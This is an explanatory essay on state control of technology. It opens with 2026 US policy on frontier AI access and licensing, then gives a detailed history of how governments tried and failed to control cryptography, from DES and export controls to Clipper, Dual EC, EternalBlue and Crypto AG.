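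On 21 May 2026, the motives against control clearly outweighed those for it. The White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, but called the ceremony off about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the draft, like the order Trump later signed, kept early government access voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump said the country was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He also spoke of jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

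Personal access seems to have mattered a great deal, and Trump might well have signed the order if different people had spoken to him that week. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke to him between the Wednesday evening and the Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who favoured signing, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 of Trump's political allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

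Frazier and Rozenshtein think the order's opponents were defeating their own purpose. They argue that without a settled procedure, officials would still seek access through back channels, and a serious AI-enabled attack would produce a rushed and excessive response.

### Four triggers for deeper control

The Cairo Review names four developments that could overcome such resistance in the United States and bring classified AI projects, government priority for chips and power, or eventually a takeover:

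- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold, for example in hacking, biology or autonomous research, especially if its developer admits that general release is unsafe.
- Officials lose sight of the frontier because they learn of a major training run or release too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for operations.
- A foreign shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival's military use of AI threatens the American lead.

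Mythos was an early case of a model crossing such a threshold, and the military already relies on private models, but neither has led to a takeover. The essay argues that this is because seizing a laboratory would raise slow and difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution, while the state can get much of what it wants from a company that stays private. The list is one analyst's judgement, and people could easily disagree about what counts as "widely recognised". Its most worrying implication is that one country's response to a trigger can become a trigger in another. According to the essay, Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will override private companies, so American control could be the shock that leads Beijing to tighten its own.

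### How general is the tendency?

An administration that disliked regulation on principle moved a long way toward it in two months, which is the best evidence that these pressures are general. Trump signed a revised order 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models 10 days after that. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies got the newest models, according to two unnamed people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that the administration approved releases. Leicht says such moves are neither Machiavellian nor malicious, and that although officials often partly reverse them, some part usually remains.

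The same government has also left a lot undone. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the government's own testing centre, still without a permanent head, had stopped publishing its research by November. Under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, committees of the companies' own boards will review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A state determined to build a monopoly would be unlikely to leave testing and compliance reviews to others.

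Any government with a capable intelligence service probably wants to see dangerous capabilities early and keep them from enemies. Whether that grows into a wish for exclusive control depends on how long a lead lasts, how few companies hold the technology, and what the country would lose in trade and research. In Washington in 2026, it also depended on who was able to reach the president by phone.

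## How did governments try to keep control of cryptography, and why did they fail?

Cryptography is the best-documented case of governments trying to keep a widely useful information technology to themselves. Until the 1970s, almost all its users were militaries or diplomats. The NSA designed the US government's ciphers, broke foreign ones, and had few rivals outside other governments. Over the next 25 years, American and British officials tried to preserve this position by hiding inventions, shaping public standards, pressuring researchers, limiting exports, and promoting an encryption chip that the government held a key to. But by 2000, ordinary computer users could buy or download ciphers with keys too long for anyone to guess.

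Governments wanted to control cryptography mainly so they could keep reading other countries' messages, which gets harder each time a foreign government adopts a good cipher. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) also describes worries that published research might alert foreign governments to flaws in the ciphers they already used, or expose weaknesses in American ones. American ciphers stayed in service for decades, and in 1982 the NSA was working on equipment it expected to use until 2030.

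### Inventing in secret

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to share a key beforehand, for example by courier. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that this might be unnecessary. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), Ellis took the idea from an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories, who had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it because they knew exactly what it was. The two sides would need no shared secret because the receiver would do the scrambling.

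Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson wrote up another in 1974, according to an O'Reilly textbook. Cocks's method relies on the fact that a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot work out the primes from their product in any reasonable time. The receiver publishes the product, which anyone can use to scramble a message, but only the receiver knows the primes needed to unscramble it.

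GCHQ kept all this secret. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the same basic idea, now called public-key cryptography, without seeing any classified work. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a cipher much like Cocks's. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's director at the time, writes that the MIT group offered its report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and got 7,000 requests. In an internal history, the NSA complained that it had regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified and "now it was out in the open".

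GCHQ revealed its earlier discovery only in December 1997, and Diffie accepted that the British had invented the technique in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Secrecy had given GCHQ a lead of about six years on the idea and four on a working cipher. The lead could hardly have been much longer, because secrecy rules applied only to the agency's own staff, and outsiders could reach the same idea using mathematics found in any university library.

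### A standard with a short key

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorised a withdrawal, and keep resending it until the machine was empty. IBM's cipher became the basis of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, adopted in 1977 for unclassified government data. Banks and other businesses used it too.

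DES has a 56-bit key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Corrigan-Gibbs found from declassified documents that IBM had started with 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they compromised on 56. In public, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) was closer to the truth, reporting that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key but had not tampered with the cipher's design. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect people and companies from everyone except a country with a serious codebreaking effort.

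A single popular standard also appealed to the NSA because it might drive rival ciphers out of the market, leaving the agency with fewer to break.

Critics also distrusted the eight substitution tables inside DES, because IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen them. Many suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, who had helped design the tables, gave the reason for the silence 20 years later. By 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the difference spreads through the cipher. DES mixes message bits with key bits using an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For two messages *a*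 and *b* and a key *k*,

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference that enters a table without knowing the key. If some differences come out of the table more often than others, the attacker can gradually work out the key. IBM chose tables that made such patterns rare, so the attack on DES needs more than 10¹⁴ chosen blocks of text.

After talking to the NSA, IBM kept these design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked well on many other ciphers and reduced the American lead. Academics began publishing the attack in 1990, so the secret lasted about 16 years. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but the published attack supports his account, since it is impractical against DES. The NSA had allowed the public a well-designed cipher with a key short enough for a rich country to guess.

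### Letters, secrecy orders and persuasion

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warned the institute by letter that its publications and conferences on ciphers might break the rules on arms exports. Journalists at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that nobody at the agency had prompted the letter, though officials there were considering using the arms rules in the same way.

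Hellman, who was due to present work with two of his students that October, consulted Stanford's lawyer. The lawyer thought publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, "we can't go to jail for you". On the lawyer's advice, Hellman gave the talk himself, with the students standing beside him on stage, because a tenured professor could better survive a long court case. The government took no action.

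The patent system gave officials a much stronger power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency that believes disclosing an invention would harm national security can require the Patent Office to issue a secrecy order, even against a private inventor who has never seen a classified document. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that between 4,100 and 5,100 orders had been in force at any time over the previous two decades. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945. Agencies still use the law. The Federation of American Scientists reported 5,520 orders in force in September 2014.

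Two secrecy orders in the spring of 1978 caused a public outcry. Under one, George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, faced two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his encryption device to anyone but federal agents. The other covered a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle planned to sell for citizens' band and marine radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the order did not state who wanted the secrecy or why. Officials lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

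Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in the open literature. He had approved the Nicolai order himself when his reviewers disagreed, choosing to "err on the side of national security", according to a declassified NSA article quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021). But the law applied only to people who sought a patent, so anyone who only wanted to publish in a journal could ignore it.

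Inman therefore wanted a new law like the one for atomic secrets. The NSA's draft would have let a government board withhold cryptographic information for up to five years. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal was "dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to reduce the Pentagon's hold over trade and universities.

That left the NSA with persuasion. In October 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he spoke publicly about the dangers of uncontrolled publication. A group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then designed a voluntary review system, which began in 1981. Researchers could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency could suggest changes, cuts or a delay. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, but neither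 authors nor publishers had to accept the result. Davida cast the only vote against the plan, fearing that voluntary review would become compulsory.

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the system, and the NSA had objected to only two, both of which were resolved by agreement. He explains that the system would be hard to copy elsewhere because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency reading them understood the subject. Even so, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

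The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 it offered to fund Adleman's work in place of the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder. Adleman feared that the agency would classify the results, and the foundation eventually funded the work. Reviewing grants was also a poor way to stop discoveries. The NSA had earlier approved the grant that led to RSA because Rivest's application was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

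### Export controls that worked at home

The government could no longer stop people from learning about strong ciphers, but for another 20 years it kept most of them from using one. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) attributes this to export controls. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer, and getting one could take months. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could build a stronger version for Americans, but that cost more and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Most companies therefore sold one weak version to everybody. Export rules thus weakened security inside the United States without Congress ever having to vote on domestic controls.

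In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Probably neither side liked this much. An ordinary personal computer could break such a key in about a month, too soon for a company with long-term plans to protect. But even weak encryption was a serious problem for the NSA if enough people used it, because its interception equipment had only a fraction of a second to check whether each message was worth recording.

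Software was especially hard to control. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not object to the book, which it treated as protected speech, even though it treated the same program on a disk as a munition.

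Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction by claiming a constitutional right to publish his encryption code electronically. In August 1997 a federal judge agreed that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning they required the government's permission before speaking. The appeals court upheld the decision on 6 May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. But on 30 September the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government then relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide, so the case left no binding appeals ruling.

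### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed a different policy, under which the public would get strong encryption but the government would still be able to decrypt it. ACM (1994), a long report from the computer scientists' professional association, examined the proposal. It relied on the Clipper chip, which was meant for telephones and similar devices and used Skipjack, an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. The government held a copy of each chip's permanent key "in escrow". Before an encrypted conversation could begin, the two chips exchanged a block of data containing that conversation's temporary key, encrypted with the permanent key. Investigators with legal authority to listen could use the permanent key to recover the temporary one and decrypt the call.

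The receiving chip refused to work unless this block looked genuine, but it tested this with a checksum (a short number computed from the rest of the data) of only 16 bits. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a program could generate random blocks until one passed. Each block had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing, and a computer could easily make enough attempts. Someone who did this got the full strength of the NSA's cipher while sending a block that was useless to investigators.

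NIST (1994) replied that the basic design still met its objective and that using it was voluntary. That was a weak defence, because the people the police most wanted to overhear had the most reason to cheat or buy something else. Clipper's commercial problem was probably worse than its technical one, because few Americans wanted a telephone to which the government held a key, and foreign customers had even less reason to want one. Diffie and Landau write that few people adopted the standard.

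### What each extra bit costs

All these policies except Clipper depended on finding a key short enough for the NSA to break and long enough for businesses to accept. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a machine that tests *r* keys a second needs 2ⁿ/*r* seconds to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine to show what this meant for DES. It tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, the times are as follows:

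| Key length | Who wanted it | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | US export policy from 1992 | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA, for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | The compromise in DES | 9 days |
| 80 bits | The government, for Clipper | about 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | Users by the late 1990s | about 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. According to EFF, in a public contest that July the machine searched 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours, so it had tried only about a quarter of them.

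At a government workshop in 1976, most participants thought that a machine to break DES would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to complete a search. The EFF built its machine in less than a year for under $250,000. Dr. Dobb's reported that weeks earlier, a senior Justice Department official had denied that the FBI could crack DES.

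A codebreaking machine a thousand times faster offsets only about ten bits of key length, which the defender can add with almost no extra computation. Even at that speed, searching all 128-bit keys would take 10¹⁷ years. Users asked why they should accept a weak cipher when a strong one cost no more, and the government never had a good answer. A fixed limit on key length could not last either, because as computers got cheaper, a small campaign group became able to break keys that only the NSA could have broken in an earlier decade.

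### Why the controls collapsed

The US government retreated in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the more business-minded Commerce Department. It then allowed companies to export 56-bit products more freely for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In September 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. A year later Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would largely stop mattering for exports, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. When the European Union freed exports among its members and close partners that June, the United States followed within weeks.

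Academic research had made strong ciphers public in the 1970s, but the NSA remained dominant in practice for years because there was "a supply but no demand", as Inman put it. The internet created that demand, because shops and banks could not do business online without encryption. By 1997 the American computer industry led the world in strong encryption, and Microsoft and others were lobbying openly to export it, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). They had support from the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Of the 16 experts responsible for that report, 13 had security clearances.

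The controls were unpopular, and foreign competition also made them expensive, because European and Asian companies were willing to sell what American companies could not. In 1998 the US government persuaded 32 other countries to agree on a common limit of 64 bits for uncontrolled mass-market products, but each country could apply the limit as it liked. Europeans then learned more about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic, and became keener to have their own encryption. Open-source software also left the government with fewer companies to regulate, since foreign programmers could add strong encryption to any program whose code was public.

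Congress and the courts mattered mostly as threats. In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports from controls passed all five House committees that had to consider it, and the administration changed the rules itself rather than lose its power over them. The change also avoided the risk of losing Bernstein's case in the Supreme Court. Gore, who was running for president, needed support from Silicon Valley. Even the NSA dropped its opposition in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Commercial demand seems to have mattered most, because it gave the other causes their force. Courts and universities had been a nuisance to the NSA since the 1970s, but the government relaxed the export rules only when the rules threatened a large industry.

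### What the agencies kept

The agencies arguably gave up control of cryptography but kept most of their access to other people's messages. The rules of 2000 support this view. Companies still had to submit products for a technical review before exporting them, and the rules distinguished sharply between private customers and foreign governments. The rules also kept tighter limits on equipment for protecting large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau identify as the main target of American communications intelligence. A separate law had required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks since 1994.

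Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not who sent it, to whom or when. Diffie and Landau think that records of these details were more useful against terrorists than wiretaps. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that users also choose bad keys and make other mistakes that let an agency read their messages. The NSA could still influence the standards that companies built into their products, though weakened encryption later harmed governments as well.

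These methods let the NSA read many messages, but they gave it much less than a monopoly, because it could no longer decide who was allowed to use a strong cipher. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

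## How did control of cryptography weaken the states that imposed it?

The US government relaxed its export rules in 2000, but the weak ciphers that programmers had written to satisfy them stayed in web browsers and servers for another 15 years. American agencies and companies used that software too, so a weakness meant for foreigners also exposed them. Similar problems came from a suspect random number generator, from wiretapping equipment built into telephone networks, and from software flaws that the NSA kept to itself. Covert access doesn't always backfire, though, and it gave Britain and the United States some of their greatest intelligence successes.

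### Export-grade keys

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two computers first agree on a cipher. Under the export rules, many programs carried a strong set of ciphers for Americans and an "export-grade" set for everyone else. Export-grade RSA keys had at most 512 bits. (That is much weaker than it sounds beside the 56 bits of DES, because an attacker breaks RSA by factoring a number, which takes far less work than trying every possible key.)

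*Attack of the week* (2015), by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains why experts had mistakenly thought these leftover weak ciphers were harmless. They assumed that two modern programs would choose a strong cipher anyway, that hardly any servers still offered the weak ones, and that an attacker would have to factor a new number for every connection. Researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA discovered the mistake with a tool they built to test how browsers and servers handled unexpected messages.

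The resulting attack, called FREAK, requires the attacker to be between the victim and the website, for example by controlling a wireless network. The attacker changes the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key, and the server sends one. The browser should refuse the weak key because it never asked for one, but some programs accepted it, according to CERT/CC's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). The attacker then factors the key and can read or alter the traffic.

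Servers often kept the same export-grade key until they were restarted, which rarely happened, so an attacker could factor the key once and use it against all of a site's vulnerable visitors. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent about $100 to crack the key of the NSA's own website. They could then insert content into the site but had no access to the agency's internal network.

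Logjam followed in May 2015 and attacked the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key. Two computers share a large prime *p* and a number *g*, both public. One picks a secret number *a*, divides *gᵃ* by *p* and sends the remainder. The other does the same with its own secret number, *b*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by *p* again. Both get the same remainder, that of *gᵃᵇ*, which is the key. To find the key, an eavesdropper has to work out *a* or *b* from the numbers sent.

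Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, exploited the fact that most of the eavesdropper's work depends only on the prime *p*. After a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, they needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. Programmers had copied the same few primes widely. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that 82 percent of vulnerable servers used the same prime, which exposed connections to 7 percent of the million most popular websites that offered encryption.

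No publicly known theft has been traced to either attack, and browser makers fixed their programs soon after the researchers reported the flaws. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK was a poor tool for ordinary criminals, who would struggle to intercept traffic between a victim and a website, but well suited to foreign intelligence services. Export controls had therefore left a risk mostly for people whose secrets were worth a state's effort to steal, including American officials.

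### A backdoor for nobody but us

The Logjam researchers also estimated that a state could afford a far larger version of the week-long step for the 1,024-bit primes in common use. Breaking one or two of these primes would let it read traffic on a large share of the world's private networks, and leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done so. American intelligence officials call this kind of weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". The argument is that an agency can tolerate such a flaw in products its own country uses because exploiting it takes a computer, or a secret number, that no rival has.

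A random number generator called Dual EC looked like an ideal case. Ciphers need unpredictable numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. CIO notes that NIST standardised Dual EC after the NSA had championed it. The generator uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, which a computer can multiply by whole numbers easily but cannot divide. From its secret internal state *s*, it produces an output based on *sQ* and takes its next state from *sP*. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

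*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*.

Someone who sees one output and knows *d* can calculate the generator's next state, and from it every later output. (The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.) To anyone who lacks *d*, the numbers look random. The NSA has never admitted to knowing *d*. In 2013, documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden raised the suspicion that it did, and NIST then told people to stop using the generator.

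Juniper Networks, an American company, had built Dual EC into firewalls sold to businesses and governments, including American agencies. It used its own value of *Q* and meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have made *d* useless, but the software skipped that step because of a programming error. In 2012 someone got into Juniper's code and changed *Q*. Whoever knew the matching *d* could then decrypt the private-network traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper found and disclosed the change in December 2015 but has declined to say more about the intrusion.

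The episode exposes a gap in the NOBUS argument. Dual EC's mathematics held up, in that only the holder of a secret number could use the backdoor, but an intruder had changed which number that was. An intruder with access to Juniper's code could have planted some other backdoor, and Juniper found an unauthorised administrator password at the same time. But swapping a few constants that already looked random was much easier to hide than adding new code, and the change went unnoticed for about three years.

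### Wiretaps with a second user

Police wiretaps used to require a technician to attach a pair of clips to the phone line. Modern telephone exchanges can intercept calls in software, because many countries require phone companies to have this ability. An operator enters a phone number, and the exchange copies calls on that number to the authorities.

In Greece, intruders used that software to copy the calls of the prime minister, the mayor of Athens and about 100 other prominent people, including an employee of the US embassy, from 2004 until early 2005. Prevelakis and Spinellis, two computer scientists who published a technical account of the affair, describe how the intruders reprogrammed Vodafone Greece's exchanges with rare sophistication. Their program used the exchange's own interception capability, as Spinellis explains elsewhere, and hid its presence. Vodafone had received the interception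 code with a routine upgrade but had not bought the separate control system that would have recorded each tap, so nobody noticed that these taps had no warrants.

In *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, Schneier (2007) treats the abuse of a police eavesdropping system as wholly predictable. Cryptographers commenting on the case differed slightly over the remedy. Matt Blaze, who had broken the Clipper chip's safeguard in 1994, saw proof that interception interfaces attract abuse. Steven Bellovin also stressed logging and good procedure, both of which Spinellis found severely lacking. With better records, the Athens intruders might well have been caught sooner, but the code that made the taps so convenient would have remained.

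A similar but much larger breach came to light in the United States in 2024, when investigators found that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several telephone companies. The Record reported that the hackers stole records of who called whom, when and where, and in some cases intercepted audio and texts. Their targets included officials from both presidential campaigns. The FBI and CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, said in a joint statement that the hackers had also copied information about people under court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

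The wiretap law's share of the blame is less clear. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by the law firm Alston & Bird, the hackers "may have" got into the built-in interception system. But a senior FBI official told reporters that this system was only one of several targets and that the campaign began with "much broader" aims, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Phone companies keep call records for billing regardless of the wiretap law, so the hackers would have found plenty to steal without it. The mandate gave them another target, but no one has shown that it gave them their way in.

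At the start of December 2024, with the hackers probably still inside the networks, a CISA official advised Americans to use encrypted messages and calls where they could. This advice was awkward for governments that had spent decades trying to limit encryption. CISA (2025) and its foreign partners later warned of related intrusions into critical infrastructure on several continents, which fed a worldwide espionage system.

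### EternalBlue and the choice to keep a flaw

Agencies can also gain access without weakening anything themselves, by keeping secret the zero-days they hold, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. The NSA reportedly spent more than five years using its program EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and began publishing them in 2016. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017, and the group released EternalBlue a month later.

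Many organisations had not installed the fix. In May, the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments attributed to North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. In Britain, the NSA's closest foreign partner, it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, followed in June. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread to large companies elsewhere, including the American drug maker Merck, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Flashpoint (2017), a security company, noted that both spread through a Windows flaw, though NotPetya also used stolen passwords and would have done some damage without EternalBlue.

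The government already had a procedure for deciding whether to keep such flaws secret, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, set up under President Obama. It published the rules only in November 2017, amid what The Washington Times (2017) described as growing concern about its hoarding of exploits. Dark Reading (2017) also linked the publication to the Shadow Brokers leak. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies, law enforcement and departments such as Commerce and Treasury. The board weighs how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, and how likely others are to find it. The charter favours telling the supplier unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and the board reviews each undisclosed flaw annually. But agencies can exempt flaws covered by non-disclosure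 agreements, for example with the company that sold them.

The White House statement that accompanied the charter, reproduced in *Document* (Sauter, 2017), acknowledged that cyber threats posed significant risks to national security and public safety. Some former practitioners doubted that a committee could make the necessary technical judgements. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* quotes Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who called the process "ill-equipped" to make them. The article adds that if outsiders rarely find the flaws the government has found, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose any.

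### How often do others find the same flaw?

Two groups of researchers tried to measure this in 2017 and got quite different answers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examines 207 exploits that a private group developed between 2002 and 2016, the sort of tools that governments buy. Analysts searched public databases and mailing lists for signs that someone else had found and revealed each flaw. In the median year, others had revealed the flaws used by 5.76 percent of the exploits, and over all 14 years the share was about 40 percent.

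In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used 2,679 records of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it, which was true of 340 flaws, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android, and for both, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

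Herr and colleagues could only count duplicate reports that arrived in a short window, because people stop reporting a flaw once a repair is out. This makes their figure too low. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, since bug hunters paid by Google or Mozilla may all look in the same easy places, while an intelligence agency keeps flaws that are harder to find. Ablon and Bogart's collection is more like an agency's, but only 127 of its exploits had exact dates. They compared that collection with what the public found, so neither study shows how often the NSA and its Chinese counterpart hold the same flaw. An earlier version of *Taking Stock* suggested that rediscovery of secret American flaws might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but Herr and colleagues dropped that claim when they revised the paper.

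If outsiders find a fraction *r* of the remaining flaws each year, the share of a stockpile that they have found after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

At 5.7 percent a year, that gives 1 − 0.943⁵, or about a quarter, after five years.

| Yearly rate | Basis | Found within 5 years | Found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Private exploit collection | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% | All four open-source programs | 49% | 74% |
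| 21.9% | Android alone | 71% | 92% |

The higher figures are probably too pessimistic over long periods, because outsiders find the easy flaws early and the remaining ones are harder to find. But 5.7 percent may be too low even for RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart also fitted a survival model that assumes a constant risk, and estimated that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. That implies a risk of about 13.5 percent a year, close to the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found. The two RAND figures need not agree, since they come from different calculations on different subsets of the exploits, but policymakers who quote only the lower one are using the figure most favourable to secrecy.

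An agency also holds more than one flaw. Even if outsiders have only a 5.7 percent chance of finding each flaw within a year, the chance that they find at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.943²⁰, or about 69 percent, assuming the discoveries are independent. AI models that search for flaws could raise these rates. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a later RAND study, estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working, which means replacing those that expire, would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years.

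None of these rates includes theft. The Shadow Brokers took many tools at once and did not have to rediscover anything. Ablon and Bogart's findings give an agency good reason to expect that a typical flaw will stay secret for years, but they do not show whether the agency can guard its own files.

### Ultra and Crypto AG

The best argument for secret access is that it has worked, sometimes for decades. Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from high-level enemy ciphers in the Second World War, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Building on Polish work from the 1930s, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages about submarine positions, supply convoys and troop movements. The Allies hid this carefully. Before attacking a convoy they had found through Ultra, they might send a reconnaissance aircraft where the enemy would see it, so that the Germans would think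 the aircraft had found the convoy. Germany never concluded that Enigma was broken, and the British government kept the secret from the public until 1974.

Even Ultra was fragile, and skill at breaking enemy ciphers did not make Allied ones safe. When German submarines in the Atlantic adopted a new version of Enigma in February 1942, Bletchley Park could not read their messages for about ten months. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading a cipher that the Allies used for their Atlantic convoys, and the Allies did not replace it until June 1943.

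The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970 and rigged many of its products so that they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought from the company over the years, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s because they feared exposure, but the CIA continued the operation until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020, using the CIA's internal history.

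The operation did harm, though largely to others. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality suffered when the operation became public. The operation also had a large gap in its coverage, because the Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never bought its machines.

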